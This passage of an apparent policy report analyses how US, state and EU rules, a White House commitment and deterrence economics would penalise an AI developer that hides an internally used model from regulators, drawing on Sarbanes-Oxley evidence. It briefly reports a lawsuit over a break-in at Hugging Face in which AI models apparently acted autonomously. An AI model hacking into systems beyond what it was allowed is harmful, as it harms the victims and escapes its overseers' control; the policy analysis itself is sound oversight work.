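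Section 4(e) bans false statements only in reports under section 4(d), which a developer publishes when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a purely internal model never needs such a report. The ban does not cover the quarterly summaries or reports of safety incidents.

The omission may be a drafting error, since other parts of the bill punish false information in less important documents. Developers must register with the Under Secretary, and false information in the registration statement carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. But the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models, so a company could register truthfully every year while hiding a model.

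A prosecutor could still try to punish a false summary under section 4(j), which sets a penalty of up to $1 million for any violation of section 4 and counts each day as a separate violation. The prosecutor would argue that a summary omitting the most dangerous model is not the summary the bill requires, so the company remains in violation until it sends a proper one. The company would reply that Congress specified which reports must not contain false statements and did not include these summaries. Extending section 4(e) to every report and summary under the Act would remove the doubt.

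The bill relies more on outside assessors than the state laws do. Every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it has followed its framework and to assess its internal controls. The framework must cover all the developer's frontier models and explain how the developer decides whether to use each one internally. Developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years must also hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO assesses risks from internal use as well as public release and reports at least every six months. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time.

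A company could defeat the IVO's access rights by concealing a model. Section 5(e) gives the IVO access to records, staff and systems "upon request", but an assessor who doesn't know about a model won't ask for its logs. The annual auditor's right under section 4(c) is broader, because the company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit and the section does not mention a request. A company that hid a model from that auditor would probably violate section 4 each day it withheld the records. The IVO should have the same right, and the company should also have to volunteer the existence of every model within the assessment's scope.

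The bill requires the lead auditor to certify the results of the annual audit, and a senior official of the IVO to certify that its report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. It does not require any officer of the developer to sign, even on the report that the company sends the Under Secretary after each IVO assessment. The company does face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report, and unlike section 4(e), the penalty clause contains no explicit requirement that the company acted knowingly.

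As a result, the person who certifies that nothing is missing has to rely on access that the company controls, while the executives who know which models exist don't certify anything. An IVO can lose its licence for knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts, but it hasn't broken this rule if a company has deceived it.

The bill also contains no whistleblower protection. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The bill doesn't specify whether "new" includes duties that states imposed before it passed. If it does, the bill would replace California's ban on misleading statements, which covers quarterly summaries, with a ban that doesn't cover them.

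The bill's prospects looked poor by autumn. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September) described Congress as at an impasse over AI legislation and President Trump as still opposed to it.

### Whether the general law on false statements fills the gap

If the FRONTIER Act passed unchanged, federal prosecutors could still use 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general law against lying to the federal government. Section 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement, or hide a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", in a matter within federal jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The bill does not mention section 1001, but the section would still apply because it covers reports sent to federal agencies in general.

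Section 1001 would fill part of the gap. A developer's managers could go to prison if the company told the Under Secretary that it had assessed every model in internal use and they knew this was untrue. Section 1001 can also apply to voluntary statements, so an executive who lies to a federal agency about the company's models may be committing a crime even without the bill.

Criminal liability for false statements works less well against omissions. Prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the missing fact, and the bill requires a summary of risks, not a list of models. They would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person knew the summary was false. If nobody signs the summary, each executive can say that someone else wrote it. Having an officer certify that a list of models is complete would help with both problems, because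 omitting a model would make the certification false and the signature would identify who made it.

Section 1001 also can't replace a civil penalty, which a regulator can seek for carelessness and with less proof. It doesn't normally cover the summaries that companies send to California and New York, because those go to state rather than federal officials. Whether it applies to lies told to a private IVO is less certain, so the bill should expressly ban them.

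### The White House commitment and the FTC

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Trump. Duball describes a four-point plan of internal controls and independent audits. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), and to give their oversight staff the authority to keep models from hacking into systems. The plan also calls for outside assessments and for an independent committee of each company's board to review reports on the controls.

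A board committee that regularly asks which models are running would make it harder for a few managers to hide one from the directors. But Duball's account mentions no duty to tell the government which models exist, and the White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce parts of it anyway. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the agency has long treated a company's broken public promises about privacy and security as deception. The FTC could apply the same theory to a developer that falsely told customers that independent auditors had reviewed its internal controls.

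To win a deception case over a hidden model, the FTC would have to show that the company's promise was specific enough to break, and "robust internal controls" is vague. It would also have to show that the deception was likely to matter to customers, who may not care about a model they can't buy. Business customers might care, though, if the company had used an unsafe internal model to write the software it sold them.

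Even a successful case may not lead to a fine for a first deception under section 5. Instead, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order. The FTC would also need the political will to act. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

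### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cyber capability. The group said OpenAI's published framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework.

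The complaint shows that outsiders can help enforce a published framework. They could compare OpenAI's rules with what it said about the model at release, which would not have been possible if OpenAI had never announced the model.

Private litigation has reached internal models more directly, because the break-in at Hugging Face had a victim outside the company. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco alleging a violation of California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot use the models' autonomy as a defense. A hidden model that only speeds up research would leave no obvious victim who could sue.

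At the end of September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Because the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, an investigation can reveal more than an outsider's complaint. The European Commission can also request information from developers, and a misleading answer is itself punishable. A direct question about every model in internal use would therefore be more useful than a general one about safety practices.

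### What the undeclared model would cost

The table compares the main instruments. New York's law is similar enough to share a row with California's.

| Instrument | What a developer reports about internal use | Whose signature | Who checks | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A public framework and quarterly risk summaries | No officer's signature in California | State officials, without routine access to internal records | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for later ones in New York |
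| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice of powerful models, risk assessments and serious incidents, if the Act applies | The company signs the Code | The Commission and outside evaluators | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A public framework and quarterly risk summaries | The auditors and IVOs | Annual auditors; IVOs at least every six months for the largest developers | Up to $1 million a day in some reports; unclear for quarterly summaries |
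| Joint Commitment | Nothing to the government, as far as is known | The companies | Outside assessors and a board committee | No penalty of its own; possible FTC action |

In the 120-day example, one or two summaries would omit the model. Each could count as a misleading statement under SB 53, for a total penalty of at most $2 million. If the company had also skipped the required assessments, the state might add violations of the framework, but SB 53 has no provision for counting each day as a separate violation.

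Under the FRONTIER Act, skipping those assessments for 120 days could cost up to $120 million. If the managers secretly followed the framework and concealed only the results, prosecutors would have to rely on the uncertain argument about summaries, or on the company's failure to give its auditor full access. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million if the AI Act covered the model. Whether any of these fines would deter a developer depends on what it gains from the violation and how likely it is to be caught.

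Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days before completing a full technical assessment, and courts generally can't block it during that time, so a company couldn't use the model while it disputed the order. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. But this power may not apply on day 30, because concealment alone is not a ground for suspension. If the hidden model were valuable but not imminently dangerous, the government could fine the company and ask a court to enforce its reporting duties, but the company might lawfully keep running the model.

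An order would also cover some of the suspended model's descendants. It would automatically cover any model that the company develops after receiving the order and trains largely on the suspended model's outputs. It would cover a successor finished before then only if the Secretary named it, which the Secretary could do only by knowing that it existed.

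## Calculating whether a penalty deters concealment

The maximum fines that could apply to a hidden model range from $1 million to more than $1 billion. Whether a fine would deter a company also depends on how much the company gains from hiding the model and how likely it is to be punished. The standard way to weigh these factors against each other comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 article was reprinted in a later collection as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974).

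### Becker's condition

Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more, on average, than the lawful alternatives. He wrote the value of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Here Y is the income from the offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the value the offender places on a sum of money. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − p × f. Writing F for the penalty and G for the gain from concealment, a company is better off declaring its model if

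p × F > G

G is smaller than the full value of the model, because a company that declares a model can usually still use it. If declaring the model would mean four months of testing before staff could use it, G is the value of a four-month head start.

The condition assumes that the company keeps its gain even if the regulator finds the model. If discovery wipes out the gain, the company receives G with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. Declaring is then the better choice if

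p > G / (G + F)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state deciding whether to violate an arms control treaty. A hidden AI model is closer to the first case, because the benefit carries over to its successor. If a regulator took back a share r of the gain by delaying the successor, the threshold would be p > G / (F + rG).

### The 120-day example in figures

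Suppose that a company has a yearly turnover of $40 billion and that hiding the model for 120 days is worth $200 million to it. The fines are only illustrations, because the laws that set them may not cover this case.

| Penalty | Total | Chance of punishment needed if the company keeps its gain | Chance needed if discovery removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fine of $1 million | $1 million | Never deters | 99.5% |
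| $1 million a day for 120 days | $120 million | Never deters | 62.5% |
| 3 per cent of turnover | $1.2 billion | 16.7% (one in six) | 14.3% (one in seven) |

A company that keeps its gain can treat either of the smaller fines as a business expense. Even if it were certain to pay $120 million, it would be $80 million better off. Taking back the gain makes the $120 million fine a much stronger deterrent but adds very little to the $1.2 billion fine, which is already six times the gain.

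The daily fine fails to deter concealment no matter how early the regulator finds the model. If the gain builds up evenly, the model earns the company about $1.67 million a day, while the fine grows by only $1 million. On day 30 the company has gained $50 million and owes $30 million. With a fixed fine of $120 million, a company that was certain to be found out before day 72 would lose money. Avenhaus analyses a similar case, in which a violator's gain grows until detection and a thorough inspection at the end of the year is sure to find the violation. If the penalty exceeds a full year's gain, the final inspection is enough to deter the violation. Otherwise, earlier inspections can help by cutting the gain short.

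The fine of 3 per cent of turnover looks much stronger, but whether it deters concealment depends on the assumed gain. If the head start were worth $2 billion, the fine would not deter concealment even if punishment were certain. Turnover is also an awkward basis for punishing misuse of internal models, because a developer that keeps its best model to itself may not sell much. For a developer with a turnover of $300 million, 3 per cent is $9 million, so the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million would apply instead. That is still far below the assumed gain.

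### What must happen before a company pays

The p in Becker's condition is the chance of punishment, which is lower than the chance of discovery. In *Deterrence*, a chapter on criminal justice reform, the criminologist Daniel Nagin describes the chance of punishment as the product of several probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. To punish a company for hiding a model, the regulator must discover the model, prove that the company broke a duty to declare it, and impose the full penalty rather than settle for a token sum.

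Suppose the regulator discovers half of all hidden models, proves a violation in two-thirds of those cases and imposes the full fine in half of the cases it proves. Multiplying these gives a p of one in six, so the expected penalty from a $1.2 billion fine would be $200 million, only just matching the gain. If the regulator discovered one hidden model in five, as in an earlier example, p would fall to one in fifteen and the expected penalty to $80 million.

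In this calculation, raising the chance of proof by a quarter has the same effect as raising the chance of discovery by a quarter, and it may be much cheaper. A clear definition of "extensive" internal use might raise the chance of proof, as might a signed statement that a list of models is complete. Nagin cautions, however, that equal improvements at different stages may not deter equally, because each stage harms the offender in its own way. An arrest can damage someone's reputation and career even without a conviction. A developer could similarly lose staff and customers once people learn of a hidden model, whatever a court later decides. If discovery alone cost the company $100 million, a one-in-two chance of discovery would add $50 million to the expected penalty.

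### Why a huge fine cannot make up for rare discovery

Only the product of p and F matters to an offender who is indifferent to risk, so a government could apparently save money by discovering very few violations and punishing them very severely, as Becker himself argues. Police and courts are expensive, whereas a fine mostly transfers money from the offender to the state. In the example, a $20 billion fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being imposed would have the same expected cost as a $200 million fine that was certain to be imposed.

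Offenders can pay only what they have, which limits how well fines deter. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that firms as well as individuals may be unable to pay the full amount for which they are liable. If the chance of punishment were one in a thousand, a fine would have to reach $200 billion, five times the company's turnover, for the expected penalty to match the gain. If the company could raise only $50 billion, the expected penalty would be no more than $50 million, however large the fine. A company could make the problem worse by running the model through a subsidiary with few assets, so a law should make the parent company liable too.

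A threat to destroy the company can also backfire. Hamdani and Klement, who discuss the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its conviction, argue that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm may discourage monitoring for misconduct inside it. An AI company's compliance staff might hesitate to look for undeclared models if finding one could bankrupt their employer. Judges and ministers may also be unwilling to impose such a penalty, which lowers p.

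Evidence on ordinary crime also favours raising the chance of discovery. In a review for economists, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) reports that studies of increased police presence consistently find a deterrent effect, while studies of lengthening already long prison sentences find a modest one at most. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises another of his 2013 reviews, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

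Nagin's later chapter describes some of the studies. When young people in Florida turned 18 and faced adult courts, their offending did not fall noticeably. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious offence could bring 25 years or more in prison, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 per cent, but the extra imprisonment probably cost more than the crimes it prevented would have. A randomised trial found that people paid overdue court fines when they faced an imminent and near-certain spell in prison, even a short one, a result the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that the certainty of a punishment deters people only if the punishment is unpleasant enough.

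These studies are about burglars, teenagers and people with unpaid fines, so their findings may not apply to executives with legal departments. In Becker's model, certainty deters people more than severity only if they like taking risks, at least within the range of punishments they face. People who dislike risk would respond more to severity. Company managers may also plan further ahead than teenagers and pay closer attention to the size of a fine, but no study here tests this on AI developers.

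Delay also matters. Tyler (2025) summarises the literature as ranking the likelihood of punishment first in deterrent effect, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, since some people would rather get a prison sentence over with, but he agrees that postponing a fine always benefits the person who owes it. If managers discount future money by 15 per cent a year, a $1.2 billion fine that arrives four years later is worth only $686 million to them when they decide. To deter them, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 29 per cent, rather than 17 per cent if the fine were immediate.

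### An officer's own calculation

The calculation so far treats the company as one decision-maker, but individual people decide whether to hide a model, and their gains and losses can be very different from the company's. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, ask whether punishing employees is worthwhile when the company is already liable. A company facing a fine has good reason to discipline employees who might cause one, which is an argument against punishing them separately, but the worst it can usually do is dismiss them and reclaim some pay. If senior managers chose to hide the model, they are unlikely to discipline themselves.

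Prison changes the calculation because a person's wealth doesn't limit how severe it is. A text on corporate crime from Open Casebook makes this point and adds that corporations can't be imprisoned, only made to pay. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), writing about environmental damage, regard prison as a second-best option when an individual's assets or a legal maximum keeps fines too low. A $1 million cap on the fine for hiding a model is a legal maximum of this kind.

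Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the offender's lost earnings to the value they place on their freedom. Suppose an officer earns $3 million a year and owns 0.1 per cent of the company. If concealment raises the company's value by $200 million, the officer's shares gain $200,000. Two years in prison would cost the officer $6 million in pay alone. The officer should refuse to sign a false statement if the chance of prison exceeds 3.3 per cent, about a fifth of the chance needed for a $1.2 billion fine to deter the company. Prosecutors may find it hard to prove that the officer knew about the model. But if the regulator discovers half of all hidden models and one discovery in ten sends the officer to prison, the chance of prison is still 5 per cent.

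A founder with a tenth of the shares would gain $20 million, more than three times the lost pay, so prison would have to deter them mainly through fear of losing their freedom. A regime should therefore require a signature from at least one senior officer who knows what the company runs but has little to gain from its lead. The signature helps only if the officer can refuse to sign without losing their job, or if the refusal alerts the board or the regulator.

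The company may also try to compensate its officers for the risk by promising to repay their fines or offering a large bonus to an officer who signs. If everyone could pay in full, such deals would make it irrelevant whether the law fined the company or the officer. Pommey (2026) shows that how the law divides fines between them does matter when the people responsible cannot pay in full. No deal can transfer a prison sentence to the company, but a big enough bonus could still persuade some officers to risk one.

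### Why some violations continue under occasional audits

The calculations above treat p as fixed, but a regulator decides how often to audit, and a company tries to anticipate that decision. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys mathematical models of such contests. Researchers first developed these models for arms control in the 1960s and later applied them to auditing and environmental monitoring.

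In the simplest version, a company declares or hides a model while the regulator decides whether to audit. Assume an audit always finds a hidden model and leads to the $1.2 billion fine, and that the company keeps its $200 million gain. An audit costs the regulator $5 million. An undiscovered model does $200 million of harm to the public, and discovery halves that harm. The table shows each side's result in millions of dollars.

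| | Company declares | Company hides |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator audits | Company 0; regulator −5 | Company −1,000; regulator −105 |
| Regulator does not audit | Company 0; regulator 0 | Company +200; regulator −200 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the company always declares the model, the regulator saves $5 million by not auditing. If the regulator never audits, the company gains by hiding the model. The regulator would then rather audit, and once it does, the company would rather declare.

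In the stable outcome, or equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. If the regulator audits with probability a, hiding earns the company 200 × (1 − a) − 1,000 × a on average, which is zero when a is one in six. If the company hides a model with probability q, an audit saves the regulator 100 × q on average and costs 5, so the regulator is indifferent when q is 5 per cent. In a large industry of similar companies, about one in twenty would hide a model.

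If the fine doubled to $2.4 billion, the regulator could halve its audits to one in twelve, and the company would still hide a model 5 per cent of the time. That rate depends only on the cost of an audit and the harm that discovery prevents. A regulator that can adjust its audits freely would therefore need cheaper audits, or audits that prevent more harm, to reduce concealment.

Avenhaus describes an exception, ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. The transport operator keeps the fines, so a larger fine makes inspections more profitable and reduces fare-dodging. The best inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the real figures roughly matched this. The model also predicted that inspectors would break even, but they collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers had learned to recognise them.

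The regulator can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance. If it announces that it will audit slightly more than one company in six, and companies believe it, hiding a model loses money on average and every company that does the calculation will declare its models. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The regulator should still keep the audit dates secret. It must also keep paying for audits that find nothing, which a finance ministry may see as waste. A law that fixes a minimum number of audits would make the commitment more credible.

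A limited number of visits also weakens deterrence. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and faces someone who can count the inspections. Suppose the inspector has one visit in four quarters and can detect only a violation in progress. If the visit comes in the first quarter, the company can cheat safely in the other three. With the payoffs above and one planned violation, von Stengel's formula gives the inspector a one-in-nine chance of visiting in each of the first three quarters and a two-in-three chance of waiting until the last. The company still expects to gain a third of what an undetected violation would earn. Audits that examine earlier records, and a right to return after a visit, would remove much of this advantage.

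Avenhaus's models also allow for false alarms, which make honesty less attractive. If an honest company had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm that cost it $100 million, declaring would cost it $5 million on average. The threshold for the $1.2 billion fine would rise only from 16.7 to 17.1 per cent, but more frequent or more expensive false alarms would raise it further.

Companies may object that audits treat them as suspects. Avenhaus reports the same complaint from arms control officials, who disliked models in which a state that had ratified a treaty might break it. He replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without calculating what the state would gain by cheating.

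### Lower penalties for companies that confess

A company that has already hidden a model may keep hiding it because confessing would bring the full fine. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, recommend giving offenders a reason to report themselves. Self-reporting saves the authorities the cost of finding offenders and replaces an uncertain punishment with a certain one, which risk-averse offenders prefer.

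If the chance of punishment is one in four, the $1.2 billion fine has an expected cost of $300 million. A company would rather confess if the penalty for confessing is below $300 million. But if that penalty is below the $200 million gain, the company can profit by hiding the model for 120 days and then confessing. The reduced penalty should therefore be between $200 million and $300 million.

A penalty that grew by $2 million for each day of concealment would meet this condition and encourage companies to confess early. A company that confessed on day 30 would pay $60 million, slightly more than the $50 million it had gained. If it waited until day 120, it would pay $240 million. Early confession is especially valuable for internal models, because the regulator might still be able to prevent most of the harm.

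Self-reporting cannot replace detection, however. If the chance of punishment were only 5 per cent, the expected fine would be $60 million. Any penalty low enough to persuade the company to confess after 120 days would then leave it with a profit. A company that discovers an undeclared model through its own checks did not choose to hide it, and should face little or no penalty if it reports the model promptly. Otherwise, it will have a reason not to check.

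It is harder to decide how to treat individual officers. Angelucci and Han observe that schemes for corporate self-reporting often protect the employees involved and reduce the company's penalty. Protecting employees weakens the threat of prison, but without protection the officers who hid the model may prevent the company from confessing. One compromise would be to protect only those who report the model before an investigation begins, and to let an individual officer claim that protection even if the company refuses to confess.

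### Managers who misjudge or ignore the risk

Becker's model requires managers to respond to the risk of punishment, but not to know the exact probabilities or calculate like economists. Tyler finds that estimates of risk often shape behaviour, but not always. In one study that Nagin describes, young men thought they were more likely to go to jail for car theft once they reached adulthood, but the researcher found no convincing evidence that this changed their behaviour.

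Deterrence depends on the chance of punishment that managers believe they face. If the true chance is 25 per cent but overconfident managers put it at 10 per cent, they will expect the $1.2 billion fine to cost them $120 million on average instead of $300 million, and they will hide the model. Publicising successful audits might correct this mistake, but more secret investigations would not.

Loyalty can also make the calculation unreliable. An officer who believes the company is protecting the world from a less careful competitor may sign a false statement even with nothing to gain personally. Loyal colleagues are less likely to report the model, which lowers the real chance of discovery. Such people may be more likely to obey a law they consider legitimate than one that merely threatens them.

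The most serious problem is that managers may believe winning the race to build advanced AI will make later penalties irrelevant. They might expect the winner to become too important to punish, or too rich to care about a fine. Suppose they put the normal chance of punishment at 25 per cent, but think there is an even chance that success will make the company impossible to punish. They would then put the overall chance at 12.5 per cent, and the expected fine would fall from $300 million to $150 million, less than the $200 million gain. They may also value the lead at far more than $200 million. Raising the fine does little to deter managers who don't expect to pay it. A regulator would have more influence over them if it could find the model during the race and delay its successor.

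## What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did for financial reporting

The probabilities in the calculations above are only examples, because no government has yet made AI executives certify which models they run. Financial reporting provides real evidence, since the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies have had to certify every quarterly and annual report since August 2002, and they risk prison if they knowingly sign a false one.

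Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and an accounting scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom. Both companies had published audited accounts, and senior executives at both said they had not known the figures were false. The Act made this excuse harder to use by requiring chief executives and chief financial officers to sign a certification of their company's financial reports. It also changed who chooses auditors, who inspects them and what they test, so researchers have struggled to tell how much of any improvement came from the signature requirement.

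### How the rest of the Act supports the signature

Under section 302, both officers state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also state that they have set up procedures to bring important information to their attention and have evaluated whether these work. According to FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies preparing certificates, they must also disclose weaknesses in the company's internal controls and any fraud, however small, by employees with a significant role in those controls. An officer who avoids asking questions can't truthfully sign all this, even if the accounts turn out to be correct.

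Section 906 requires a further certificate and makes a false one a crime. According to FaegreBD (2002), a law firm's note from the month after the Act passed, the officers must certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law. An officer who signs knowing this is untrue faces up to $1 million in fines and up to ten years in prison. If the officer acts wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. The two officers may sign this certificate together, but Perkins Coie's *practical guidance on section 302 and section 906 certifications* notes that each must sign a separate one under section 302.

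A regional manager might record a $50 million sale that never happened. The chief executive can't check every invoice, so their signature on the financial reports is only as reliable as the people and procedures behind it. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's financial controls every year, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor report on them. One such control might require someone outside the sales department to match every recorded sale with a delivery and a payment. To get the false sale past this check, the manager would have to forge documents or recruit an accomplice. Many companies also ask department heads to sign internal statements about their own figures, so the manager would have to lie to the chief executive in writing.

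Section 301 requires a committee of independent directors to hire, pay and oversee the auditor, so an auditor that finds a false sale can report it to them. Before the Act, executives often chose the firm that checked their own figures. The committee must also give employees a way to report accounting problems. Section 303 bars officers and directors from misleading the auditor. The Act also protects employees who report fraud, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

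Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonuses and profits from selling company shares that they received in the 12 months after the false report. They can owe this money even if someone else committed the misconduct. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto. The SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the company's fraud, but he agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million.

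Section 304 also makes it riskier for executives to avoid asking questions, because an officer who fails to notice a fraud may still lose a year's bonus. A similar rule for AI executives would give them a reason to look for undeclared models inside their own companies.

### The HealthSouth acquittal and the rarity of convictions

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. He had founded HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company that overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and he had certified its accounts in August 2002. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had run the fraud themselves, hidden it from him and accused him to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

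Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew they were false. Shareholders who sued him in an Alabama court had a lower standard of proof to meet, and in 2009 the judge found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The two outcomes show the value of having civil penalties as well as prison. Making officers certify which checks they carried out would also help, since it is easier to prove that a check never took place than what somebody knew.

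Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to certifying false accounts. He testified that he had threatened to resign in August 2002 rather than sign, but that Scrushy persuaded him to sign. He went to prosecutors the following March. By his account, the new penalty frightened him but did not stop him from signing, because he was already part of the fraud and refusing could have exposed it. An officer who had helped to hide an AI model would face the same problem every quarter, which is another reason to protect those who confess early.

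Convictions under section 906 have remained rare, partly because prosecutors seldom need it. They can charge an executive who lies to investors with securities fraud, for which another part of the Act set a maximum sentence of 25 years, or with mail or wire fraud. Adding a charge for a false certificate may give the jury more to consider without lengthening the sentence much. The low number of convictions therefore suggests that executives who falsify accounts have more to fear from older laws than from section 906, but it doesn't show that they escape punishment.

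The SEC has made more use of the certificates in civil cases. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency can sue officers for signing a false section 302 certificate as well as for failing to sign one.

Prosecutors would have fewer other charges to bring against an executive who hid an AI model. They could use the general law on false statements to the federal government, but fraud charges may not apply, because hiding a model may not defraud any investor or customer. A certification offence for AI would therefore have to support more prosecutions on its own than section 906 ever has, so its wording needs more care.

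### Less manipulation of accounts, more manipulation of the business

Managers can make profits look better without inventing sales. They can manipulate the accounting, for example by assuming that nearly all customers will pay their bills, or they can change real business decisions, for example by cutting the research budget just before the end of the year. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) measured both kinds of manipulation at 8,157 non-financial companies between 1987 and 2005.

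Their measure of accounting manipulation starts from the difference between a company's profit and the cash it takes in, which accountants call accruals:

accruals = profit − cash from operations

Accruals are normal because companies often record a sale before the customer pays. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimated how large a company's accruals should be, given its sales growth, its property and equipment, and the pattern in its industry that year. They treated any difference between actual and estimated accruals as a sign of manipulation. To find manipulation through business decisions, they looked for unusually low cash flow, which can result from discounts that bring sales forward; unusually low spending on research, advertising and administration; and unusually high production, which spreads fixed costs over more goods.

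Accounting manipulation grew steadily from 1987, rose sharply in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act, while manipulation through business decisions increased. The same changes appeared among companies that had only just met a profit target, which are the most likely to have manipulated their results. Cohen and colleagues think that companies switched methods because auditors and regulators are less likely to question a pricing or production decision than an odd accounting entry. They cite a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in which 80 per cent of participants said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target.

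The Act can't explain all of the increase in manipulation through business decisions, because the combined measure of it was already above its trend in 2000 and 2001. An unusual year can also raise a company's score on the accounting measure without any manipulation. When Cohen and colleagues examined 12 companies with very high scores, more than half had large write-offs or restructuring costs. They also acknowledge that bad publicity and prosecutions, rather than the Act, may have caused the decline in accounting manipulation.

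Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, tried to reproduce the original results, with mixed success, and repeated the analysis with different methods and later years. Their findings supported many of the original conclusions, but the trends depended on some choices of method, and after the Act companies were less inclined to swap one kind of manipulation for the other.

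Even so, AI regulators should expect some switching. If a law punished false lists of models, developers might classify more models as experiments to avoid declaring them. Regulators would need figures on experimental use as well as declared models to notice this.

### How much the signature itself achieved

Every listed company had to start certifying its reports within weeks of the Act, so researchers cannot compare similar companies with and without certification. An earlier SEC order allows a narrower test. On 27 June 2002, the SEC told the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate, in most cases by 14 August.

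*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared the share prices, trading volume, volatility and bid-ask spreads of companies that certified on time with those of companies that did not. It found no sign that investors learned anything new from certification. Investors may already have known which companies had accounting problems. Executives who had lied in their accounts could also lie in the certificate, so signing did little to distinguish them from honest executives.

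Certification could still deter fraud despite this result. If fear of prison persuades a finance chief to correct the accounts before signing, share prices may not move on the day of the signature. Certificates may also be more informative about companies that outsiders find hard to judge. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that banks' share prices did rise when their executives certified under the same order. AI developers' internal systems are probably at least as hard to judge as banks' loans.

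Other studies try to separate the effects of section 302 from those of section 404. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, cites work by Iliev that compared companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 began to apply. The larger companies showed less accounting manipulation. Officers in both groups had to sign certificates, so the difference probably came from the controls rather than the signature.

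Cunningham also cites a contrary study by Bajra and colleagues, which found that compliance with section 302, but not section 404, was associated with better financial reports. He thinks certification and stronger audit committees are probably more effective than audits of controls, because the wrongdoers are usually officers rather than auditors.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether internal controls or signed certifications did more to improve financial reporting, and none of these studies measures how much fraud the threat of prison prevented. Lawmakers who copied only the certification requirement would have no good reason to expect the results of the whole Act.

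### What internal controls cost and what they miss

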